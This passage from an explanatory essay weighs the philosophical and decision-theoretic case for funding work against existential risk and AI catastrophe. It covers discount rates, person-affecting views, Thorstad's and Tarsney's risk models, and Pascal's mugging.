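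An international agreement could change these numbers. According to ABC Color, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that no country or company could manage the risks alone. If China slowed down too, its chance of leading would not necessarily rise, but each country would want a way to check that the other was complying. Trump has rejected an international slowdown.

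## Whether possible future people count as much as present people

The usual argument for longtermism combines the claim that people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now with the claim that bringing more happy people into existence makes the world better. Many people accept the first claim but reject the second. That changes what they should think about extinction, because nobody would remain afterwards to be worse off.

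### Why governments discount the future

Governments usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives, partly because later generations will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 100 years will earn about seven times as much, so an extra $1,000 will do less for them than for people today. This justifies discounting future money but not future pain, since a broken leg will hurt just as much in 100 years as it does now.

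Economists often separate the two with a formula:

discount rate on money = rate for time alone + (growth rate × how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer)

Someone can discount future money and still treat future people as equals. If the rate for time alone is zero, growth is 2% and the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, the discount rate is still 2%. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, surveyed 197 economists and 29 philosophers who had published on the subject, although only about half of the philosophers gave numbers. A 2% rate was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered. The median rate for time alone was 0.5% among the economists and zero among the philosophers.

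Economic growth is also uncertain. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) argues that discount rates are misleading for climate policy, partly because they use time as a stand-in for growth. If climate change made later generations poorer, the discounting formula would be a reason to give their money more weight instead of less.

Uncertainty is another reason to discount, since a benefit is worth nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it. One economist in the survey suggested a discount of about 0.2% a year for catastrophic risk. If that were the yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for 500 years, so a benefit at that date would lose 63% of its expected value. Longtermists accept this, but they already allow for extinction when they estimate the expected number of future people, so a further discount would count the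 risk twice.

### Discounting for time alone

Longtermists object to the remaining reason for discounting, which is that a person's wellbeing matters less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 500 years away counts for 1 ÷ 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of a life today. Saving one person now would then be better than saving 144 people in 2526. The table shows how many future lives would count as much as one present life.

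| Yearly rate for time alone | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 147 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The main argument against discounting future lives at a fixed yearly rate is that a date seems to have no moral importance in itself. At a rate of 1% a year, someone in 1526 could have counted her own life for more than those of 144 people today. If she had buried a poison that would kill 144 of us, few people would think the delay excused her. The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible".

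One philosopher surveyed defended discounting on the grounds that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those "nearer and dearer" to them. But closeness doesn't fall by a fixed percentage every year. Someone alive today has no closer tie to people in 2526 than to people in 2626, yet a 1% annual discount rate makes the earlier group count 2.7 times as much. An economist defended discounting by deferring to people's own preferences, since most people are impatient. Those preferences may settle how people should plan their own lives, but they don't settle how much people should care about the lives of others.

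A stronger argument against a zero discount rate is that it could require each generation to live in poverty for the sake of all later ones. Philosophers can avoid this result by limiting how much anyone must sacrifice, without claiming that later people matter less.

Discounting future lives by 1% a year would greatly weaken the case for longtermism. With a steady population of ten billion per century, the whole future would count for about ten billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that $1 billion of AI work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would then be worth 100,000 lives, half as many as the same money could save through global health. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% instead of their 0.1%, and the money reduced it by the same proportion, AI work would again save more lives than global health.

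*Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (Greaves & MacAskill)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the far future could still outweigh the present if total wellbeing grew faster than the discount rate. With 2% annual growth and a 1% annual discount rate, a year 1,000 years from now would count about 19,000 times as much as this one. But total wellbeing would have to reach 400 million times its present level, which would probably require people to settle space or create vast numbers of digital minds.

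Rejecting the discount does not show that extinction would be a loss to future people. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard discounting model takes the number of people as given. It compares benefits to people at different times and leaves open whether adding people is good.

### Helping people and creating people

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* illustrates the difference with a choice between two gifts of $4,500. One would save a child from malaria, giving her 70 more years of life. The other would raise humanity's chance of surviving this century by 1 in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation.

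On the total view, the second gift does ten times as much good. Someone with a person-affecting view can answer that the child exists and needs the money, while most of the people counted in favor of the second gift will exist only if humanity survives, and nobody misses out if they never exist.

This answer does not apply to every harm in the distant future. A company that buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years endangers people who will exist whether or not it buries the waste. Extinction is different, because the usual estimate of its harm consists almost entirely of lives that would never begin. The strongest form of the argument for preventing it therefore assumes that creating happy people is good.

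If an AI killed everyone and filled space with unconscious machines, a person-affecting view would treat the result much like any other extinction. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that if a takeover left a large population, the quality of those lives would still matter on many person-affecting views.

The case for improving such futures has a smaller margin for error, though. The Forum post notes that in an early model by Greaves and MacAskill, influencing a future world government did only about 30 times as much good as buying bed nets. If preventing extinction were ruled out as an option, a few less favourable assumptions could make bed nets the better choice.

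### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that policies change who will exist as well as how well people live. Suppose a country chooses cheap coal over clean energy. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After 150 years, perhaps nobody alive in the country would have existed under the other policy.

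Suppose Maya grows up in the hotter, poorer country that results from the coal policy and has a wellbeing of 60. Under the clean-energy policy, she would never have existed, and someone else, Noor, would have had a wellbeing of 80. The coal policy seems worse, but it has not harmed Maya, because her life is worth living and she could not have had a better one.

The total view avoids the problem, since 80 is more than 60. On narrow person-affecting views, people compare only what happens to the same individual, so either policy is acceptable as far as Maya and Noor are concerned. On wide person-affecting views, people match individuals across the two outcomes, so they treat Noor as Maya's counterpart and prefer the clean-energy policy.

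Narrow views are harder to accept. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and that any policy to prevent it will change which people are born. On a narrow view, this removes the duty to help them, so governments would have little reason to protect the climate for later generations.

Wide views give the expected answer, but they give up much of the original idea that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, because Noor gains nothing compared with never existing. They also need a rule for matching people across outcomes. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, reports an objection in which someone can either breed a horse with a good life or have a child with an even better life. Breeding the horse doesn't seem wrong, so people may not always have to create whoever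 would be happiest.

### The asymmetry

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would certainly live in agony, but not wrong for a couple to stay childless when they could have a happy child. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. A common explanation is that the suffering child would have a complaint against her parents, while a child who never exists has none.

The asymmetry is awkward for the total view, which counts it as a loss when a happy person is never born. A defender can reply that parents have no duty to prevent every loss, but this means accepting that people are not always obliged to do what is best.

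Person-affecting views have a different difficulty. If misery always counts against creating people and happiness never counts in favour, almost any future population is unacceptable. Suppose a couple could have three children, two with a wellbeing of 10 and one with −1. Only the third would have a complaint, so a couple trying to minimise complaints should have none of them. They should not have even one child, because any child might have a bad life, and the same reasoning applied to the whole world would favour extinction.

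Thomas answers that happy lives can justify creating people but don't require it. The two happy children make it acceptable to have all three, but the couple may still have none. He then asks whether happy lives can also justify making someone who already exists worse off. Suppose Adam's wellbeing would fall from 10 to 9 so that two more people could live at 9. This is wrong on "hard" views and permissible, but not required, on "soft" views.

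Even this leaves a puzzle when there are three options:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| B | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| C | 95 | 125 | 125 |

B seems better than A because Adam gains and the others have good lives. C seems better than B because the same people exist and have more wellbeing in total. But many who accept the asymmetry would allow Adam to choose A over C, since C would leave him 5 units worse off and he has no duty to create anyone. Every option then has a rival that someone could reasonably choose over it. Thomas uses a method from voting theory to settle such cycles, which never arise on the total view.

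### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is also Parfit's. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 units each have a trillion units in total. A population of 1.1 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, has 1.1 trillion. The total view therefore ranks the second population as better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

Counting possible people as much as present people becomes more troubling when it demands sacrifices from people who already exist. Thornley imagines that everyone alive today will have a wonderful life, but that they could make their own lives barely worth living to improve humanity's chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. If the only aim is to maximise expected total wellbeing, a one-in-a-million improvement in that chance is more than enough to require the sacrifice. On hard person-affecting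 views, people should refuse even if the sacrifice is certain to work, and on soft views they may refuse.

Thornley nevertheless prefers views that count extra lives. To challenge views based on what is good for particular people, he imagines one person dividing into several, as if surgeons had put each half of her brain into a new body. If the resulting lives count as benefits to the original person, enough barely good ones could justify the same terrible sacrifices. If they don't count, he argues, the view is no longer based on what is good for particular people. Defenders can reply that nobody can divide like this today, though they would still need an answer if people ever made digital minds that could copy themselves.

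Both views therefore have implications that most people find hard to believe. The total view gives simpler answers about who should exist, but it can imply that people should make almost unlimited sacrifices. Person-affecting views avoid that implication, but they need extra rules to avoid implying that we should choose extinction or can ignore climate change.

### What the asymmetry implies for the long term

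Thomas worked out four versions of the asymmetry, one for each combination of narrow or wide and soft or hard. He then applied them to a choice about humanity's future. On the present course, humanity will probably have a great future with 10²⁰ good lives, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a "drab" future with just as many people, whose lives are barely worth living on average and in some cases miserable. Humanity can do nothing, or it can replace either bad outcome with the great future, which would require the same sacrifice from people today in both cases.

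The two soft views permit people to remove either danger, while the two hard views require them to prevent the drab future. None of the four requires them to prevent extinction, but all four forbid doing nothing.

This happens because even a little misery becomes important in a large enough population. Suppose one life in a million in the drab future has a wellbeing of −1, and the chance of that future is 1%. Preventing it avoids 10¹² units of misery in expectation. If all eight billion people alive today gave up one unit of wellbeing each, the total loss would be 8 × 10⁹ units, less than a hundredth as much.

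The result depends on how happy lives offset miserable ones. If the happy people in the drab future could by themselves offset the miserable ones, one hard view would require humanity to do nothing. Thomas tentatively rejects that version. His example also leaves out the deaths of people alive when an extinction happens. On all these views, those deaths would be a strong reason to prevent the extinction.

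Thomas concludes that many views support reducing the number and severity of bad lives in the future. For someone who accepts the asymmetry, the long-term case against an AI takeover is therefore strongest if the AI would create suffering minds, and weakest if it would leave an empty universe.

### From what is best to what people ought to do

Someone may accept the total view and still deny that people have to act on it. Greaves explains that, on many moral theories, a parent may buy her child an expensive present even though a charity would do more good with the money.

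Special obligations like hers do little to help a donor choose between strangers. Someone in London usually has no personal tie to a child in Nigeria or to a person born in 2526. He might still owe more to people alive now. But even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives, global health would rank above AI work only if present people counted more than 5,000 times as much as future people.

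Rights can both support and limit the case for protecting future people. People who will exist may have a right not to inherit a poisoned planet, but someone who never exists has no right to be born. People alive today also have rights, which limit what anyone may do to them for the sake of later generations. A company that exposed everyone to a 1% risk of death without their consent would arguably violate those rights, even if its technology was likely to benefit them. This is a reason to restrain AI companies that doesn't depend on adding up wellbeing, but it doesn't determine how much a donor should spend on safety research.

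Limits on how much people must sacrifice would excuse them from ruining their own lives as in Thornley's example. These limits matter less to a donor who has already decided how much to give than to a government deciding whether to spend 1% or 20% of national income on reducing existential risk.

The asymmetry is a more serious obstacle. Thomas suggests that total wellbeing might be the right measure of how good an outcome is, even though people have no duty to increase it by creating happy lives. On that view, extinction would be immensely bad, but people would have a duty to prevent it only for the sake of those it would kill. Greaves and MacAskill warn that denying duties to people whose identities depend on our choices would also weaken the duty to fight climate change. But someone can avoid this consequence by accepting a duty to improve future lives, whoever lives them, while denying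 any duty to create more of them. Large stakes alone do not refute this position, because the position is about which stakes can create a duty.

The table shows how much of the case for each kind of work remains on different views, assuming that the work succeeds and that a takeover leaves a large population of conscious beings whose lives are worse than those in a human-led future.

| Moral view | Preventing extinction | Preventing an AI takeover |
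|---|---|---|
| Total view with no discount for time alone | The full case | The full case |
| Total view with a 1% yearly discount for time alone | Mostly the harm to people alive today and the loss of the next few centuries | Mostly the harm within the next few centuries |
| Wide person-affecting view with the asymmetry | The harm to people alive at the time | That harm, plus the worse lives of later generations |
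| Narrow person-affecting view with the asymmetry | The harm to people alive at the time | That harm, plus any misery that a human-led future would avoid |
| Total view of what is best, but no duty to create happy people | Extinction is still immensely bad, but the duty to prevent it comes from the harm to people alive at the time | The duty also covers misery and, on a wide view, the quality of later lives |
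| Special obligations to people alive today | Most of the case, unless they count thousands of times as much as future people | Most of the case, with the same exception |
| A limit on how much people must sacrifice | The full case when choosing a cause, but less when deciding how much to give | The same as for extinction |

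## How much a small reduction in extinction risk is worth

A donor who accepts the total view still has to estimate how many future lives a given reduction in extinction risk can be expected to add. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the reduction by the number of people they expect to live later. That number depends on what happens after this century, because humanity may survive one danger and still be wiped out by a later one.

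### Thorstad's result

The philosopher David Thorstad examined this problem in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a simple model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing that happens after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

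If the risk is 1 in 6 every century, the whole future is worth only five centuries. Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survival is worth v ÷ r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones.
3. The gain is (f × r) × (v ÷ r), or f × v.

Cutting this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f is worth the same whether r is large or small, because r cancels out. If r is 1 in 6 and f is 10%, the chance of survival rises by 1 in 60 and survival is worth six centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r is 1 in 600, the chance of survival rises by only 1 in 6,000, but survival is worth 600 centuries, so the gain is the same.

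In this model, a higher risk does not change the value of a 10% cut in risk, and it lowers the value of a cut of fixed size. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.5 centuries if the risk is 2% per century, but only 0.06 centuries if it is 1 in 6. People who survive this century's dangers will face the same dangers in the next, so most of the future they might have had is unlikely to happen anyway. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) notes that people often assume a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

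At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be very valuable, and that some projects may be worth their cost for people alive today, but he denies that reducing the risk is astronomically more valuable than everything else.

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that $1 billion of AI work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If humanity will always face a total risk of 1 in 6 per century, the expected number of future lives is 60 billion, and the work saves 600,000 of them in expectation, three times as many as the same money would save through global health. Their own calculation assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, which raises the ratio to 5,000.

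Thorstad also tested assumptions more favourable to longtermists, in which later centuries are worth more than this one because more people live in them. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a risk of 1 in 6 is worth 0.6 centuries. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 6.6 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 109 centuries. But growth adds far more value for optimists, who think the risk is low. With a risk of 1 in 500 per century, the same three assumptions give 50, about 50,000 and about 75 million centuries.

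Reducing the risk in every future century does not help much either. If the risk is always 1 in 6 per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only as much as two thirds of a century. Thorstad also doubts that anyone today could affect the risk thousands of centuries from now.

### The time of perils

The result is much larger if existential risk will soon be much lower. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries instead of six. A 10% cut in this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60, so it is worth 10,000 ÷ 60, or about 167 centuries.

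Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴, depends on a similar assumption. The estimate is based on humanity lasting a million years. If the risk of extinction is constant, it must be about 1 in 10,000 per century for humanity to expect to last that long.

The danger also has to end quickly. If it lasts for N centuries before the risk falls, the value of the cut is

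f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of the safe future

The first part is never worth more than f centuries. The second shrinks as N grows, because people must survive every dangerous century to reach the safe ones. The table applies the formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 1 in 6 in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
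|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 167 centuries | 80 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on improving that chance. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

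### Why risk might fall

The 167-century figure is right only if the risk falls to about 1/1,700 of its present level. Pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology is powerful, and future technology will be more powerful. Tarsney adds that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry experts today, so removing the known dangers might not make humanity safe.

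The astronomer Carl Sagan, who introduced the idea of a time of perils, thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such changes would reduce the risk so much. He considers a united world that cared about everyone's survival. The government of a country with 5% of the world's people already has a twentieth of that concern if it cares about its own citizens, so unity would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to it.

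Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason for hope. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they are rich. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but notes that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists say they have never done.

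Other writers expect people to be safer once they live on several planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, but people will not build them for a very long time.

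Many longtermists instead expect aligned AI to end the time of perils, an argument that Thorstad mentions but does not try to answer. AI systems might design defences faster than attackers can design weapons, and might check that every country is keeping its promises. In Bostrom's version, a single authority controls civilisation and manages all the dangers. Unlike a gradual increase in wisdom, this could happen within decades and affect every kind of human-caused risk.

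On Ord's figures, removing the whole risk from AI would still leave a risk of about 1 in 11 from other sources. Aligned AI would have to make that risk roughly 900 times smaller to bring it down to 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. The remaining risk would have to include mistakes by the AI, wars between groups with their own AI systems, and weapons nobody has yet invented. A single authority might prevent the wars, but it could also become a permanent dictatorship, which longtermists count as an existential catastrophe.

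There is a plausible way for the risk to fall that far, but little evidence that it will, so a donor can give each possibility some weight. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and it otherwise stays at 1 in 6, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 17 centuries. Even a 1% chance makes the cut worth 1.8 centuries, which is 18 times Thorstad's original result. A critic therefore has to be very confident that the time of perils hypothesis is false to dismiss it. But if a longtermist relies on that 1% chance, nearly all of the estimated value comes from a future that probably won't happen.

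### Three errors in published estimates

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates are much too high because they leave out three things. He published many of the calculations a year earlier in a working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

One error is to assume that people today can control the risk over the whole future. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is true only if the survivors live those 10¹⁶ lives. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of humanity lasting a billion years would require a risk of about 2 in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century.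 If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, survival would be worth only six billion lives in Bostrom's scenario, and the same reduction would be worth 60 lives.

Another error is to ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that a project doesn't reduce. In 2017, the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a total risk of 20% per century, and then assumed that the money would reduce the biological risk only in this century. The table gives the most favourable result from each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating the biological risk.

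| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With other risks included | If the money reduces only this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. All three original estimates were better than that, but none of those in the last column is. The second correction, which includes other risks, matters less if the total risk is low. At 1% per century, it hardly changes the estimates for the two smaller biological risks.

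The remaining error is assuming that humans will fill all the space they could live in. If birth rates settle at the low levels that many demographers expect, perhaps only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people and no other risks, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI work would save 300,000 lives, only slightly more than the same money would save in global health. Thorstad concedes that digital minds might not follow human birth rates. If people programmed them to expand, they could come much closer to filling the available space.

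*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), rejects Thorstad's conclusion. Longtermists can answer that Bostrom did his sums correctly but left out an assumption about later risk. If the time of perils is real, it restores most of the value that the corrections for later and background risk remove. Longtermists can also answer the population forecasts by averaging over several possibilities. A 1% chance of 10¹⁴ future lives adds a trillion expected lives, which is over 30 times the demographers' figure. Both answers make the case depend more on futures that may be unlikely.

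### Tarsney's model

To measure how far the case depends on such futures, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion (2 × 10⁻¹⁴).

That figure is deliberately low. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity spent 1,000 years working only on its survival, it would raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, and he credits them with a share of that gain in proportion to their labour. He ignores the fact that the first people to work on a problem probably achieve more than the last.

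Even a successful project helps only until some later event cancels the difference it made. A war in the year 5000 might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. The difference would also disappear if, after human extinction, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and built a civilisation of its own. The expected gain is therefore

change in the chance of survival × sum over all future years of (value in that year × chance that nothing has yet cancelled the difference)

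If events that would cancel the difference happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. With one such event every 10,000 years on average, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

Tarsney considers two futures. In one, people stay on Earth, and civilisation remains about as valuable as it is today for up to 500 million years. In the other, people begin to settle space 1,000 years from now. They spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The table compares the good done by the work on existential risk with the good done by public health.

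| Average time between cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00001 times as much | 0.0003 times |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 times | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 years | 0.001 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 million years | 0.01 times | 47 million times |

Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the chance of a cancelling event is below about 1.3% per century, assuming people settle space, or below about 1 in a million per century if they stay on Earth. Thorstad thinks the 1.3% threshold is too high, because settlers would probably spend about a thousand years developing each planet before anyone wanted to leave for the next. Accounting for that delay lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

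Nobody knows which future will happen, so Tarsney assigns what he considers very cautious probabilities. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. There is then a one in a million chance that the work does 47 million times as much good as public health, so on average it does at least 47 times as much. If he also allows a 1 in 100 trillion chance that people travel much faster and use the energy of whole stars to run happy digital minds, the average rises to over 100 billion times as much.

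An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of faster travel or of such digital civilisations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, since both seem physically possible and people might well want them. There is little evidence for choosing between such estimates, even though the result depends on them.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up if people should simply maximise expected value. But its advantage over public health may come entirely from outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone more optimistic about reducing the risk and settling space might put that probability at 10⁻⁸ or more. Tarsney also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions, because few differences that people make now are likely to last longer.

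### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In 2009 Bostrom published a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to use magic powers to reward him. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, the offer is worth 1,000 days in expectation, and Pascal should hand over his wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

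One answer to Pascal's mugging is that larger promises are less believable. If the probability that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, he gains nothing by raising his offer. Karnofsky's argument for distrusting high estimates with little evidence behind them works in a similar way. This reasoning handles a stranger who can invent any number, but it is less clear that it applies to space settlement, because the number of stars comes from astronomy and wasn't invented to persuade anyone.

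Avoiding fanaticism in general is much harder. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She accepts an offer to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. She then exchanges that for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die today.

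Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory tells people to give up something certain, however good, for a tiny chance of something good enough. The woman should make every exchange.
- A timid theory allows people to refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. At some point, she may refuse a life ten times as long because its probability is a thousandth lower.
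- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Every exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One alternative holds that extra good matters less as the total grows, so the value of a gain depends on how much good the universe already contains. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI research might then have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though neither gift could affect them. Wilkinson finds this absurd. His argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has a drawback, but someone might reasonably accept it to avoid giving in to anyone who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely they are to deliver it.

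Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Most people live this way, but it can lead to serious mistakes when many small risks add up. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that gives each of eight billion people a one in a billion chance of dying. It will kill about eight of them, but owners who follow this rule will treat the chemical as harmless because each person's risk is below the threshold.

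Tarsney describes a more careful way to set aside extreme cases. A donor lists each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes the same small share of probability from both ends, and compares what is left. This shows how much a choice depends on extremes, but not how much probability it is reasonable to remove. In his own theory, people may ignore a small chance only if doing so never leads them to choose an option that, compared with an alternative, gives no better chance of reaching any given total amount of good in the universe and a lower chance of reaching some amounts. People are so uncertain about how much good the universe already contains that this condition often forbids them from ignoring small chances. Tarsney thinks it probably requires people to favour reducing existential risk when that has the highest expected value, but he considers this a borderline case.

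A donor might also give extra weight to bad outcomes. The effect depends on whether the donor is worried about the gift failing or about the world going badly. One simple rule squares the probability of the better outcome. Suppose $1 billion of AI work raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.001%, with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake. A donor worried about the gift failing squares the 1 in 100,000 chance that it makes a difference. The result is 1 in 10 billion, so the gift counts as saving only 10,000 lives, far fewer than the 200,000 that global health work would save. A donor worried about the world squares the chances of survival instead. They rise from 0.81 to 0.810018, so the gift counts as saving 1.8 billion lives, more than the 1 billion it saves in expectation.

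So disliking risk does not always favour proven charities. It could even count against preventing extinction if the worst possible future is one in which people survive and suffer terribly.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simpler reply to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that formal decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can choose not to use it without being irrational. On this view, Pascal can keep his wallet without finding a better theory. This helps a foundation less, because the foundation still has to decide whether the theory fails for a particular grant.

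### Is AI safety work a long shot?

In Pascal's mugging, the reward is almost certainly imaginary. Many people who work on AI risk think an AI catastrophe could really happen in their lifetimes, and Ord estimates the chance this century at 1 in 10. For them, the very small probability is that one person's donation will prevent one. If $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, a $5,000 gift has about a 1 in 20 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

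Judging each donation separately can be misleading. Suppose four million people give $5,000 each, and together they reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Each donor has only a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If they all ignored chances below one in a million, none would give, and the risk would stay at 10%. Yet few people would call it fanatical to spend $20 billion to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

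Malaria donors also face long odds with each net, since a $6 net has about a 1 in 900 chance of saving a life. But charities hand out millions of nets, so malaria donors as a group almost certainly save many lives, while the AI donors as a group have a 99% chance of changing nothing. A person can reasonably care about that difference, but this is a dislike of ordinary long odds, which people also face when they insure a house against fire.

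Preventing an asteroid impact is closer to Pascal's case. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, finding the remaining large asteroids would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 in 300 billion. Even if every possible donor contributed, they would almost certainly achieve nothing.

AI work could end up in the same position if money does little to reduce the risk. If humanity always faces a total risk of 1 in 6 per century, spending $1 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000 still does more good than spending it on global health, even without counting any future settlers in space. If the $1 billion reduces the risk by only 2 in 100 billion, as Tarsney's cautious figure implies, it saves about one life. At least 10¹⁶ future lives would then have to be at stake for the money to do as much good as it would in global health, and the donor would be relying on the distant futures that remind critics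 of Pascal.

The break-even point lies between those two figures, at a reduction of about 1 in 300,000 for each $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction only three times as large, so a donor who expects the danger to continue for many centuries has little room for error about what the money can achieve.

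## How likely a catastrophe from misaligned AI is

The value of AI safety work also depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without it. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1% chance over the next century, while Ord estimates 10%. No AI system has ever taken control from humans, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. Estimates rely on expert opinion, arguments about how AI will develop, and the behaviour of existing systems.

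### Surveys of AI researchers

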